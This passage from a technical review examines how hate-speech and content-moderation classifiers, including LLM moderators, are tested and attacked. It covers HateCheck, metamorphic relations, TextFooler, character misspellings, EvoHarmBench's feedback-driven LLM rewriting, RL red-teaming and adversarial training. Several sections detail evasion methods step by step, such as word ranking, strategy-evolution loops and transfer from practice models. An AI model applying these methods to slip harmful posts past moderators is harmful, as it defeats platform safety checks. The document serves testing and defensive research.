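By September 2026, scores on the English suite were much higher. Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all from Chinese developers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 48% to 69% for the four classifiers of 2020 and 2021. MiniMax still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 objections that quote hate, sometimes with an explanation that identified the text as a quotation.

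Some of the remaining errors reflect differences in policy. All four models misclassified the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected. HateCheck labels "You are human garbage" non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group, but flagging it would be correct on a site that forbids personal insults.

Other errors are harder to excuse. Because 421 templates exist in identical versions for all seven groups, Wang and Song could measure how much the group alone affects the verdict. For a group g, they calculated

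Δ_g = average over templates t of (e_tg − average of e_th over the other six groups h)

where e_tg is 1 if the model is wrong about template t with group g, and 0 if it is right. Suppose a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches it for the other six groups. That template adds 1 to the sum for women. If the model also misses it for three of the other groups, the template adds only 0.5.

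On the hateful templates, both models missed hate against women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek. Their explanations tended to describe the sentence about women as personal dislike and the sentence about another group as hate speech. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced the gaps to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and after it was added, Hy4 missed more hate against immigrants, and its explanations sometimes cited that omission.

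High scores in English may not carry over to other languages. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) tested models in eight languages used in Southeast Asia, including Tagalog, Thai and Tamil. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.89. Before any further training, the models generally did worst on counter-speech and also struggled with negated hate. The suite has no tests designed for text that mixes languages, although people in the region often write that way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that most safety evaluations leave out mixed-language text.

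Recent HateCheck scores for guardrail models are hard to find. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) ran Llama Guard 3 on the suite, but that model is now old. Developers of guardrails more often use XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing words that look risky, to measure false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guardrail with open weights, applies contrast cases more systematically, with a pair for every subcategory of harm in its taxonomy. This is sensible because a guardrail that handles negation in questions about weapons may still fail to handle it in questions about self-harm.

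### Metamorphic testing

Writing and checking labels limits how many cases testers can produce. Metamorphic testing avoids most of this work by comparing a classifier's outputs on related texts. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a response to the oracle problem, where testers often have no practical way to find the correct output for an input.

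The tester instead states a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should change when the input changes. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines it as a property of a program f that involves at least two inputs and their outputs. Let T be a change to a text. The simplest relation for a content classifier is

f(T(x)) = f(x)

which says that the change shouldn't affect the verdict. If s is the classifier's score for a violation, a relation can also give a direction:

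s(T(x)) ≥ s(x)

For example, adding "You absolute muppet" to the end of a comment shouldn't lower its score under a policy that forbids personal insults. A tester can check this without knowing whether the original comment broke the policy. CheckList's invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations of these two kinds, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets. In one invariance test, changing the name of a place altered Google's output for 20.8% of tweets.

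Testers still have to check that the changes preserve the correct label, but they can check the rule on a sample instead of reading every altered text. A poor rule produces many false failures. One common relation is that replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the verdict, but software can easily choose a word that isn't a synonym, as TextFooler did when it replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

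A broken relation shows that at least one of two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. A classifier that makes the same mistake in both verdicts passes the test, and one that lets everything through satisfies every relation of the first kind. Metamorphic tests therefore complement labelled contrast cases but can't replace them.

Even so, they can expose many errors with little effort. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) collected 191 relations from earlier language research and implemented 36 of them. In about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are now old models, an average of 18% failed, and the failure rate for single relations reached 80%. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found similar instability in guardrails. Adding harmless Wikipedia documents to the input pushed them towards a verdict of "safe", which reduced false alarms on harmless questions but also made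 them miss unsafe content.

### MTTM

Wang, Huang and colleagues (*MTTM*, 2023) designed metamorphic relations specifically for content moderation. They began with a pilot study of how people evade filters. Three annotators read 2,000 messages from English and Chinese sources, including tweets, text-message spam and comments on the shopping site Taobao. They judged 1,476 to be toxic, which here includes spam and pornography, and 121 of those to be deliberately altered.

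The researchers sorted the alterations into eleven kinds and turned each into a relation under which a toxic text altered in this way should still count as toxic. Six kinds change characters, for example by using look-alikes or swapping neighbouring letters. Four change words, by switching language, spelling by sound ("nite" for "night"), abbreviating or splitting. The last surrounds the toxic text with harmless sentences. Spelling by sound was the most common, appearing in 36.4% of the altered messages. There is very little evidence for some of the others, since the reported shares correspond to about three messages for harmless surroundings and about one for merging adjacent characters.

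The team tested Perspective and the moderation services of Baidu and Huawei, along with two research models. They altered toxic texts that each product had flagged and measured the error finding rate, which is the share of altered texts misclassified and so a raw attack success rate. For abusive text it ranged, depending on the relation, from 19.4% to 83.9% for Perspective, from 0% to 38.0% for Baidu and from 0% to 77.4% for Huawei. The results leave out merged characters, on which none of the systems failed. On spam, the highest rates were 52.2% for Baidu (51% in the paper's abstract) and 82.5% for Huawei. Inserted symbols and spaces had almost no effect on how the two Chinese services screened abuse, probably because both clean up such characters before classifying.

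These rates leave out errors on the unaltered texts. Huawei's service flagged only 598 of the 1,515 abusive texts in their original form, so the other 917 were left out of its test. Baidu's service flagged 985 of the 1,515. Perspective's figures come from a different set of texts, so they can't be reliably compared with those of the two Chinese services.

The label check was also fairly light. Two annotators rated 1,100 altered sentences, 100 for each relation, and gave them an average of 4.51 out of 5 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. These averages can hide a relation that often destroys the meaning. Abbreviation produced the highest rate of apparent misses for all three commercial products, but it is also one of the changes most likely to stop readers from working out the insult, so some of those misses may be correct verdicts.

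Finally, Wang and colleagues added 300 failed cases to the training data of a BERT model that detects abuse. Its error finding rates fell from 12.0–81.4% to 0–5.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. The model had clearly learned to recognise these eleven kinds of alteration. But the researchers tested it with the same relations that had produced the training cases, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle an evasion it hadn't seen. All 300 additions were also labelled "toxic", and Zhu and colleagues found with detoxify that training on altered toxic texts alone can sharply increase false alarms on altered harmless comments. That problem could easily go unnoticed on an ordinary test set, which contains few such comments.

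### Limits of written tests

Testers can only write cases for abilities they have thought of. *HateCheck* says that a good score shows the absence of a particular weakness and shouldn't be taken as proof of general strength. It had no tests for emoji, so other researchers wrote *Hatemoji* (2021), with 3,930 cases. GPT-3.5 did badly on its hateful posts that contain cheerful emoji. Asking more people helps. In the *CheckList* study, the Microsoft team came up with tests that CheckList's inventors had missed, such as "I wish it was good", which implies a negative without using a negative word. But every list is finite, and people who want to evade a filter can also read it.

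The cases are also short and clear. HateCheck's average under nine words, and the researchers removed any that annotators disputed. Real posts can be long, sarcastic or dependent on the conversation around them. Failing an easy case is strong evidence of a weakness, but passing one doesn't show that a classifier can handle a difficult one. If a classifier misreads one template, it may also make the same error seven times, once for each group, so HateCheck's 3,728 cases provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would.

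The mix of cases is also artificial. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful texts and 95% of harmless ones. On HateCheck, where 69% of the texts are hateful, about 98% of its flags would be correct. If only 2.7% of posts broke the rules, as in the random Bluesky sample, about 35% of its flags would be correct. A suite can show which abilities are weak, but testers need real traffic to find out how often those weaknesses cause errors in practice.

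Published tests also lose value with age, because their cases can end up in training data. HateCheck has been on GitHub for years, and *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) mentions a later dataset, HateModerate, that includes material from it. Even training on similar cases can make a score hard to interpret. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) repeatedly retrained a classifier on texts that people had written to fool it, and the classifier's HateCheck scores rose substantially. The paper warns that some of the writers had received hints about weaknesses that HateCheck tests, so the suite was no longer a fully independent test.

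Nobody has shown how much of the improvement by 2026 comes from exposure to the test. The gap for women is some evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised the answers, since they got published cases wrong in a consistent way. A better check would be to write new cases for the same abilities, keep them private and compare the models' scores on the new and published cases.

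## Automated search that edits and rewrites text

Software can try far more texts than people can write. An automated search starts from a seed text that the classifier judges correctly, changes it, submits the new version and repeats until the classifier makes a mistake or the query budget runs out. It can find errors that nobody thought to write a test for, but it only tries the kinds of change its designers allowed.

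### The parts of a search

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 published methods from shared components. Each method combines four parts:

- a set of allowed changes, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym or swapping two neighbouring letters
- a goal, such as getting a violating comment past the classifier
- constraints, which rule out versions that differ too much from the seed
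- a rule for choosing what to try next, given the classifier's answers so far

*Searching for a Search Method* treats the allowed changes and the constraints together as the search space, a definition from 2020 that separates where a method looks from how it looks. For a seed x, the search space is

S(x) = {u : the allowed changes can turn x into u, and u meets every constraint}

The search succeeds if it finds a text in S(x) that meets the goal, but it can rarely try every text in S(x). If each word of a 20-word comment has ten substitutes, the comment has 11²⁰ possible versions, so the search needs a good rule for choosing what to try next.

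The constraints are a proxy for whether an edited text keeps its original label, since nobody can read every version. Morris and colleagues distinguish four kinds, which cover meaning, grammar, overlap with the original characters, and whether the text looks suspicious. Whether text looks suspicious depends on its context. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the example of a synonym from Shakespeare's English, which would look suspicious in a modern academic paper.

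Methods that make similar changes can have very different constraints. According to *BERT is Robust!* (2021), TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.878 between the original and altered sentences. BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to propose replacements, requires only 0.2 and may replace up to 40% of the words. The constraints alone could explain a gap between the two methods' success rates, as with TextFooler and GeneticAttack.

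### Scores, verdicts and access to internals

Developers testing their own classifier can use its internals to calculate a gradient, which measures how the score would respond to small shifts in the numbers that represent each word. This lets them find the influential words without trying each one. Of the 16 methods in *TextAttack*, only HotFlip relies on gradients. The others need only black-box access.

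With black-box access, a search can measure progress before the verdict changes only if the classifier returns a score. For example, if an edit lowers a comment's score from 0.95 to 0.84 and the threshold is 0.8, the verdict is still "violation", but the lower score shows that the edit helped.

Testers who see only the target's verdicts can instead run the search on a model of their own and submit the altered texts to the target. This depends on the two models sharing weaknesses. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) altered film reviews until BERT misjudged them, then gave the same reviews to two older types of classifier. Each misjudged only about 15% of them.

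### Word substitution, step by step

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, which needs a classifier's scores but not access to its internals. In an example from *TextAttack*, a BERT classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After TextFooler changes "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier labels it as negative with 100% confidence. The figures below for the intermediate steps are invented.

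TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the score for the correct label falls:

effect of word w = P(positive | x) − P(positive | x without w)

If a deletion also changes the verdict, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score.

| Word deleted | Positive score without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| performance | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| actor | 0.98 | 0.01 |

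It skips very common words such as "by" and "the", because replacing them would probably break the grammar, and starts with "perfect". It then finds up to 50 words with similar meanings, using lists of numbers that represent each word. Suppose these include "perfection", "full", "flawless", "ideal" and "spotless". It discards "perfection" because it is a noun, and "full" because it makes the sentence too different from the original.

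TextFooler submits the sentence with each of the other three words. The positive score is 0.97 with "flawless", 0.90 with "ideal" and close to 0 with "spotless", so TextFooler chooses "spotless" and stops. If several substitutes had changed the verdict, it would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest to the original. If none had, it would have kept "ideal", which lowered the score most, and moved on to "performance". The whole search takes nine queries: one for the original sentence, five for the deletions and three for the substitutes.

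Word substitution works on moderation tasks too. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) applied BERT-Attack to a propaganda classifier. The classifier was 94.76% confident that a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" was propaganda. After trying 26 versions, BERT-Attack changed "Despite" to "Given", and the classifier labelled the sentence as not propaganda with 54.65% confidence. The loaded phrase is still there, so this looks like a real miss, but a narrow one, since the propaganda score was still about 0.45.

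### What the ranking contributes

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts from each of several collections. On single sentences from film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. When the researchers changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Much of TextFooler's success therefore comes from finding the few words the classifier relies on.

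TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for these 20-word sentences and 4,403 for news articles averaging 885 words. Przybyła and colleagues argue that whether an attack is practical can depend on how many queries it needs, and that the usual measure, the drop in accuracy, doesn't include this.

An attack's difficulty also depends on which way it changes the label. On a classifier that separates real from fake news, Jin and colleagues found it easy to make real articles look fake but much harder to make fake ones look real. Someone evading moderation needs the harder change, so an average over both directions would overstate how easily they could succeed.

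These success rates are not adjusted for the quality of the altered text. Two judges gave 92% of 100 altered film-review sentences the same label as the originals, but a later study by Morris and colleagues found that 38% of the changes by TextFooler and GeneticAttack introduced grammatical errors. The stricter constraints in that study removed most of TextFooler's successes.

Newer models were not necessarily harder to fool. Przybyła and colleagues found attacks on Gemma, a language model from Google, up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. In one *TextAttack* experiment, retraining an older model on altered texts raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 2.2% to 29.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary reviews from 77.3% to 61.9%.

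### Misspellings by machines and by people

Other searches change characters instead of words. Their designers usually start by guessing what might confuse a classifier, so the misspellings may not be ones that people use. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Perturbations in the Wild*. They generated misspellings of offensive words with three existing programs and one of their own, ANTHRO, then looked for them in Reddit comments and in a collection of 34 million news comments. They counted a misspelling as found on Reddit if at least 50 people had used it there.

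| Program | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% of 244 | 7.1% of about 152,000 |
| VIPER | 3.2% of 31 | 0.13% of about 19,000 |
| DeepWordBug | 0% of 31 | 0.27% of about 19,000 |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% of 323 | 55.7% of about 29,000 |

The Reddit column covers only five offensive words, so the news column is better evidence. ANTHRO was bound to do well because it collects misspellings from 18 million texts that people wrote, rather than inventing them. It finds them by looking for words that sound alike and differ by few letters.

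When people alter a word on purpose, they often keep its sound, as in "republikan", or repeat a letter, as in "diiirty". Some capitalise part of a word to make a point, as in "democRATs". TextBugger's swaps and replacements can produce "gabrage" for "garbage", which few people would write on purpose, or "dub" for "dumb", which is a different word.

Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built *NoisyHate*, a test set, from misspellings that people had used online, and had humans check the result. They too conclude that these differ from misspellings made by algorithms. Machine-made misspellings are therefore a poor guide to what people write, but they expose a real weakness, since people's own misspellings also cause errors.

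The effect of a misspelling depends on which word it changes. Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. They report that its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when they randomly misspelled half of each comment, using spellings from real people. Every comment was toxic, so "precision" here seems to mean the share caught. Precision was 0.12 when a search chose which words to misspell and could use misspellings from both ANTHRO and TextBugger.

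People can choose effective words to obscure without an automated search. In a user study, *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* asked participants which words they would obscure in a post. Hiding those words harmed the classifiers almost as much as an attack with access to their internals, and much more than hiding words without targeting.

Cleaning up the text before classifying it stops some of these methods. When Le and colleagues converted accented and look-alike characters to plain letters, DeepWordBug's raw success rate against two classifiers fell from 38–68% to at most 6%. ANTHRO's success rate was still 60–91% with a spelling corrector added. A spelling corrector works from known mistakes, so it can miss new spellings that people invent.

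### Rewriting with feedback

A language model can rewrite a whole post instead of changing a word or a letter, and it can use the moderator's stated reasons to plan the next version. In *EvoHarmBench*, a study from Alibaba, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a test around this. They collected 5,002 posts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. All had got past moderation before users reported them, and a language model had selected them for signs of deliberate evasion. Two experts labelled each post independently and a third checked the result.

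The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that steers people to an outside contact. Within each category, software grouped posts with similar wording and intent, producing 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts.

The search looks for a written strategy that works on a whole cluster, instead of a separate rewrite for each post. Each of the twelve rounds goes like this:

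1. A rewriting model applies the current strategy to every post in the cluster.
2. The moderator under test gives each rewrite a verdict and a short reason.
3. A comparison model reads each rewrite beside its original and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning survives.
4. A reflection model reads the verdicts, reasons and ratings, works out whether the strategy is too obvious or too obscure, and proposes a new one.
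5. The search accepts the new strategy only if it has a strictly higher score on the same posts.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, comparison and reflection. The researchers chose it partly because it was less cautious than the leading models and would complete most of the requests.

Sharing a strategy across a cluster of posts also lets the search compare strategies when the moderator returns only a verdict and no score. If one strategy gets six posts in the cluster past the moderator and another gets nine, the search can rank the second higher.

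### How EvoHarmBench scores a strategy

For a cluster X and a strategy s, the score is

Score(s; X) = (1/|X|) Σ b_x · c_x

where b_x is 1 if the rewrite of post x passes moderation and 0 if it doesn't. The comparison model's rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives c_x, so a rating of 1 becomes 0, 3 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes 1. Because the score multiplies the two, a rewrite earns nothing if the moderator blocks it or if its meaning is lost.

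The main published result is a different measure, the readable attack success rate, which is the share of all posts for which b_x = 1 and c_x ≥ 0.5. A model rather than a person checks whether the harmful meaning survives.

Suppose a cluster has four posts. Three rewrites pass, with ratings of 5, 3 and 2, and the moderator blocks the fourth. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or about 0.44, and the readable success rate is 50%. A new strategy also gets three rewrites through, all rated 3. Its readable success rate is 75%, but its score is only 0.375, so the search rejects it. The search therefore favours rewrites that are easy to understand over a larger number that are barely readable.

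### Results after twelve rounds

The researchers tested seven leading language models as moderators. An appendix gives each model's baseline, which is the share of the original, unrewritten posts that it missed.

| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Readable success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
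| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. It was highest for pornography, at 91.7% on average, and lowest for abuse, at 62.5%.

The attack succeeded more often against three small open models, averaging 91.2% across their original and fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuning used 5,000 real posts, half of them harmful, from the same five categories. It lowered the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 92.2% to 89.1%, but the rate rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 91.2% to 91.4%, and for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 90.6% to 92.5%. Qwen3-4B's improvement came mostly from pornography, where the rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. The appendix gives no baseline for the small models on unrewritten posts, so fine-tuning may still have helped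 them there.

Feedback can't account for all of the 42-point rise for the leading models. The baseline involves no rewriting, so the rise also includes the effect of the first rewrite, before any feedback. Jian and colleagues describe the search's strategies as reusable, but the strategies were selected and evaluated on the same posts. Testing whether they are reusable would require new posts from the same clusters.

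The number of vulnerable clusters can also be misleading. Average success exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters, but the clusters came from only 47 distinct groups, which the researchers split to limit cluster size. The 42 clusters of abusive posts came from just three groups.

### Whether the rewrites still break the rules

The comparison model receives the original alongside the rewrite, which makes a hidden meaning much easier to recognise. The threshold for "readable" is also low. For contact details, a rating of 3 means that they are mostly complete but take considerable reasoning to recover, so a stranger scrolling past might never work them out.

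Jian and colleagues checked the model's ratings on 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. People found that the harmful meaning survived in 84% of the rewrites the model had called readable and 77% of those it had called unreadable, so the model's rating is a poor predictor of whether people will recognise the meaning.

The researchers go too far in treating the readable success rate as a lower bound on what people would recognise. If only 84% of the readable successes are real, the average of 80.3% falls to about 67%. Some of the rewrites that the model called unreadable would also count as successes, but they could add at most 15 points, and only if every rewrite outside the 80.3% had passed moderation. A range of roughly 67% to 82% fits the check better. This range assumes that the 438 rewrites, drawn from all thirteen moderators, are typical of the leading seven.

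The moderators' instructions required the models to let a post through when the evidence was insufficient, and to treat vague invitations to get in touch as permitted. Jian and colleagues point out that the same instructions applied to the baseline, so leniency alone can't explain the increase. But rewriting can make clear evidence unclear, and passing the rewritten post may then be the correct verdict under these instructions. Some of the apparent misses would then be weaknesses in the policy, not in the model. Stricter instructions might catch more of these posts, but they would also cause false alarms, which EvoHarmBench can't measure because it includes no harmless posts.

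### How far the results apply elsewhere

Every post had already escaped a platform's moderation, so the 38.4% baseline doesn't measure how often these models miss ordinary violations. The leading models caught about 62% of these posts. The posts are in Chinese, and some of the evasion relies on characters that sound alike or can be split into parts. Jian and colleagues expect the general problem to appear in other languages but accept that the specific patterns may not.

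The success rate depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, wrote a harmless version or returned a warning for 79% of requests. Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts without any rewriting, so twelve rounds with Qwen3-32B added only 2.8 percentage points. Part of the gap between rewriters may come from the judging, because the researchers changed the comparison model along with the rewriter.

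A real platform could also make the search harder by limiting repeated attempts, suspending accounts whose posts it keeps blocking, and giving no reasons for its verdicts. An average cluster has about 22 posts, so twelve rounds take more than 260 submissions, each answered with a verdict and a reason. Most of the gain came in the early rounds, though, so a limit on attempts would have to be strict to prevent it.

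Evaders could avoid such limits by practising on a different model. When the researchers tested rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude or Gemini on the other two, 48.7% to 55.4% succeeded. They describe this as keeping 66% to 73% of the original success rate, but these moderators already missed 32% to 37% of the posts before any rewriting. Practising on another model therefore added about 14 to 21 percentage points, roughly half the gain from running the full search against the moderator itself.

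## Finding kinds of failure that nobody has listed

A search can return thousands of misses that all come from one weakness. EvoHarmBench's rewriting search reached success rates of about 80%, but only on posts in five categories that its designers had fixed in advance. To find an unlisted kind of failure, testers have to use some of their attempts on attacks that are less likely to succeed.

### Why rewarding success narrows a search

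Suppose a classifier misses 60% of sarcastic insults, 20% of misspelled ones and 5% of those phrased as questions. Testers who make all of their 1,000 attempts with sarcasm get about 600 misses. If they divide the attempts equally among the three kinds, they get about 283 misses but learn about all three weaknesses. Software rewarded for each miss will drift towards sarcasm.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) reports that attacker models trained this way tend to repeat nearly identical successful attacks, while models that are only given a prompt write more varied attacks that seldom work. Most of this research tries to get harmful answers out of chatbots rather than fool content classifiers, but the incentive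 to repeat what works is the same.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing in three training runs. One language model attacked another and earned a reward only when an automatic judge scored the answer as harmful. Tava compared the attacks that the trained and untrained attackers wrote for the same 26 harmful requests:

retention = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

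Here d_b is the average distance between the attacks for request b, measured by an encoder. If the average distance falls from 0.20 to 0.126, retention is 0.63. After 24 updates, retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the success rate of a first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Variety didn't fall straight away, and in two runs it first rose well above its starting level. All three runs used the same reward, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a different reward would have helped.

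An obvious remedy is to reward novelty as well. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) trains the attacker to maximise the average of

R(y) − β D_KL(π‖π_ref) − λ_E log π(x | z) + Σ λ_i B_i(x)

where π is the attacker, z its prompt, x the text it writes and y the target's response. R(y) is the reward for success. The second term penalises the attacker for drifting too far from the language model it started as, π_ref. The third is larger for texts that the attacker was unlikely to write, which encourages randomness. Each B_i measures how much x differs from earlier texts, so this bonus shrinks if the attacker repeats itself. The weights β, λ_E and λ_i set the balance.

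New wording can still exploit an old weakness. Beutel and colleagues first gave their attacker a long, varied list of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker often relied on a small set of tactics, even though its attacks looked diverse by the usual measures. The researchers therefore had it attempt each goal repeatedly and rewarded it for changing its style or tactics. They report that this produced considerably more varied attacks than earlier methods did.

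### Crowdworkers against a classifier

Earlier projects relied more on people. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a BERT classifier would mark as safe. "Offensive" meant not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. After every 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier, and in later rounds workers had to get past both the original and the latest version.

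| Round | Task | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single messages | 4.56 |
| 2 | Single messages | 2.56 |
| 3 | Single messages | 1.60 |
| 4 | Replies in a conversation | 2.89 |

The workers soon stopped relying on obvious words. The researchers compared 100 messages from the first round with 100 that workers had written without a classifier to beat. Profanity fell from 13% to 0%, while negation rose from 12% to 23% and figurative language from 11% to 19%.

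In the fourth round, workers found a kind of failure that single messages couldn't have exposed, because the researchers had changed what they could submit. For example, "reading the menu doesnt count" is an insult when it replies to someone who says they love to read, but nothing in the reply is offensive on its own. The size of the jump in the average score is uncertain. An appendix reports that 76.8% of messages in this round got past both classifiers. With two tries per point, that would imply an average score of about 4.7.

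Retraining on adversarial messages helped against new attacks of the same sort. On test messages from the first three rounds, the final single-message classifier had an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a classifier retrained on the same number of offensive messages whose writers weren't trying to fool a classifier. But on ordinary Wikipedia comments, retraining on adversarial messages lowered precision from 0.85 to 0.71, so a larger share of the flagged comments were harmless. All the adversarial messages were offensive, and the harmless examples came from friendly small talk, so the classifier saw few harmless messages that resembled attacks.

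### Four rounds of hate speech

*Learning from the Worst* describes a larger project that collected both kinds of error. Twenty trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds, and 54% of the entries were hateful. The researchers trained the first classifier on 11 public datasets and trained a new one after each round. From the second round on, half the entries were contrast cases that annotators made from the other half.

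| Round | Annotators' instructions | Entries misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invent entries freely | 54.7% |
| 2 | Use a list of suggested tricks | 34.3% |
| 3 | Take ideas from real hateful content | 27.8% |
| 4 | Do the same, concentrating on one group | 27.7% |

In the first round, the classifier wrongly flagged 64.6% of harmless entries and missed 49.2% of hateful ones. (The paper's text swaps these figures, but they fit the total only in this order.) Part of the later fall in errors may come from the contrast cases, because annotators wrote those without seeing the classifier's output. But the annotators were also getting better at the task, which would hide some of the classifier's improvement.

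The annotators narrowed their search much as software does. In the second round, some found a sentence pattern that fooled the classifier and reused it with different groups' names, partly to cover more groups and partly to raise their success rate. The researchers banned such templates, partly because a classifier quickly learns to recognise them. They then asked annotators to draw ideas from real hateful content, and the share of hateful entries containing subtle or implicit abuse rose from 15% in the second round to 29% in the fourth.

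These harder entries were also harder to label. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. Expert annotators reviewed the disputed entries. The classifiers also learned some of the annotators' habits, and did substantially worse on entries by people whose work wasn't in the training data. Entries from a new person may therefore reveal failures that another thousand from the same team wouldn't.

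### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The nonprofit Redwood Research wanted to know whether human adversaries could make a classifier's misses extremely rare. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to read three sentences of a story and reject a proposed fourth if it introduced a physical injury. They chose this rule because ordinary people could check it easily.

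After training a classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, researchers attacked it in three ways and retrained it each time. For the first attack, contractors wrote snippets by hand that the classifier got wrong. For the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets. For the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Clicking on a word brought up possible replacements, ranked by how far they would lower the score.

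The researchers then measured how long contractors needed to find one failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining therefore roughly doubled the effort, with or without the tool. An ordinary test would not have shown this, because the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in a set of 100,033 new ones. Such low miss rates depended on a very strict threshold, about 0.002, at which each classifier rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless snippets. The filtered stories were still about as good as unfiltered ones because the software could propose another sentence, whereas a platform can't replace a user's comment in the same way.

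The remaining failures seemed milder, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. The worst of these that the original classifier missed involved a character who had lost a hand, while the worst that the final one missed only implied that a character's father had died. When the researchers attacked the classifiers with the same tool, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. The remaining failures were therefore milder partly because of how the contractors searched and partly because the classifier had improved.

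Snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its weaknesses had been there from the start and that three rounds of attack had not removed them. The time it takes to find each failure doesn't show how many kinds remain, because a contractor with one reliable trick can find failures quickly.

### AdaTest

A person can tell whether a test is valid but can only write a few each minute. A language model can write hundreds, many of them wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, combined the two in a tool called AdaTest, which works like this:

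1. The tester starts a topic with a few example tests.
2. GPT-3 receives about seven of them and writes 25 to 150 more.
3. The tool runs the new tests on the target model and ranks them by how badly it fails.
4. The tester reads the top few, rejects any with the wrong expected label, and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic.
5. The accepted tests become examples for the next round.

The tester can therefore start from tests that the model passes and work towards one that it fails. One user looked for negative remarks that a commercial service would label positive. The service gave "This is not good" a positive score of 0. A suggested variant about pizza scored 0.28, one about snails scored 0.6, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" scored 0.94.

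In a study with ten experts, AdaTest users found about five times as many failures per minute as CheckList users. Separately, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political opinions that Perspective would flag as toxic, and found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a simpler interface. They always used the simpler interface first, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain at most a 2.5-fold improvement. Six other people then checked whether the opinions were fit to post. They approved opinions about twice as often when the writer shared the political view expressed, so people imitating another group are a poor substitute for its members.

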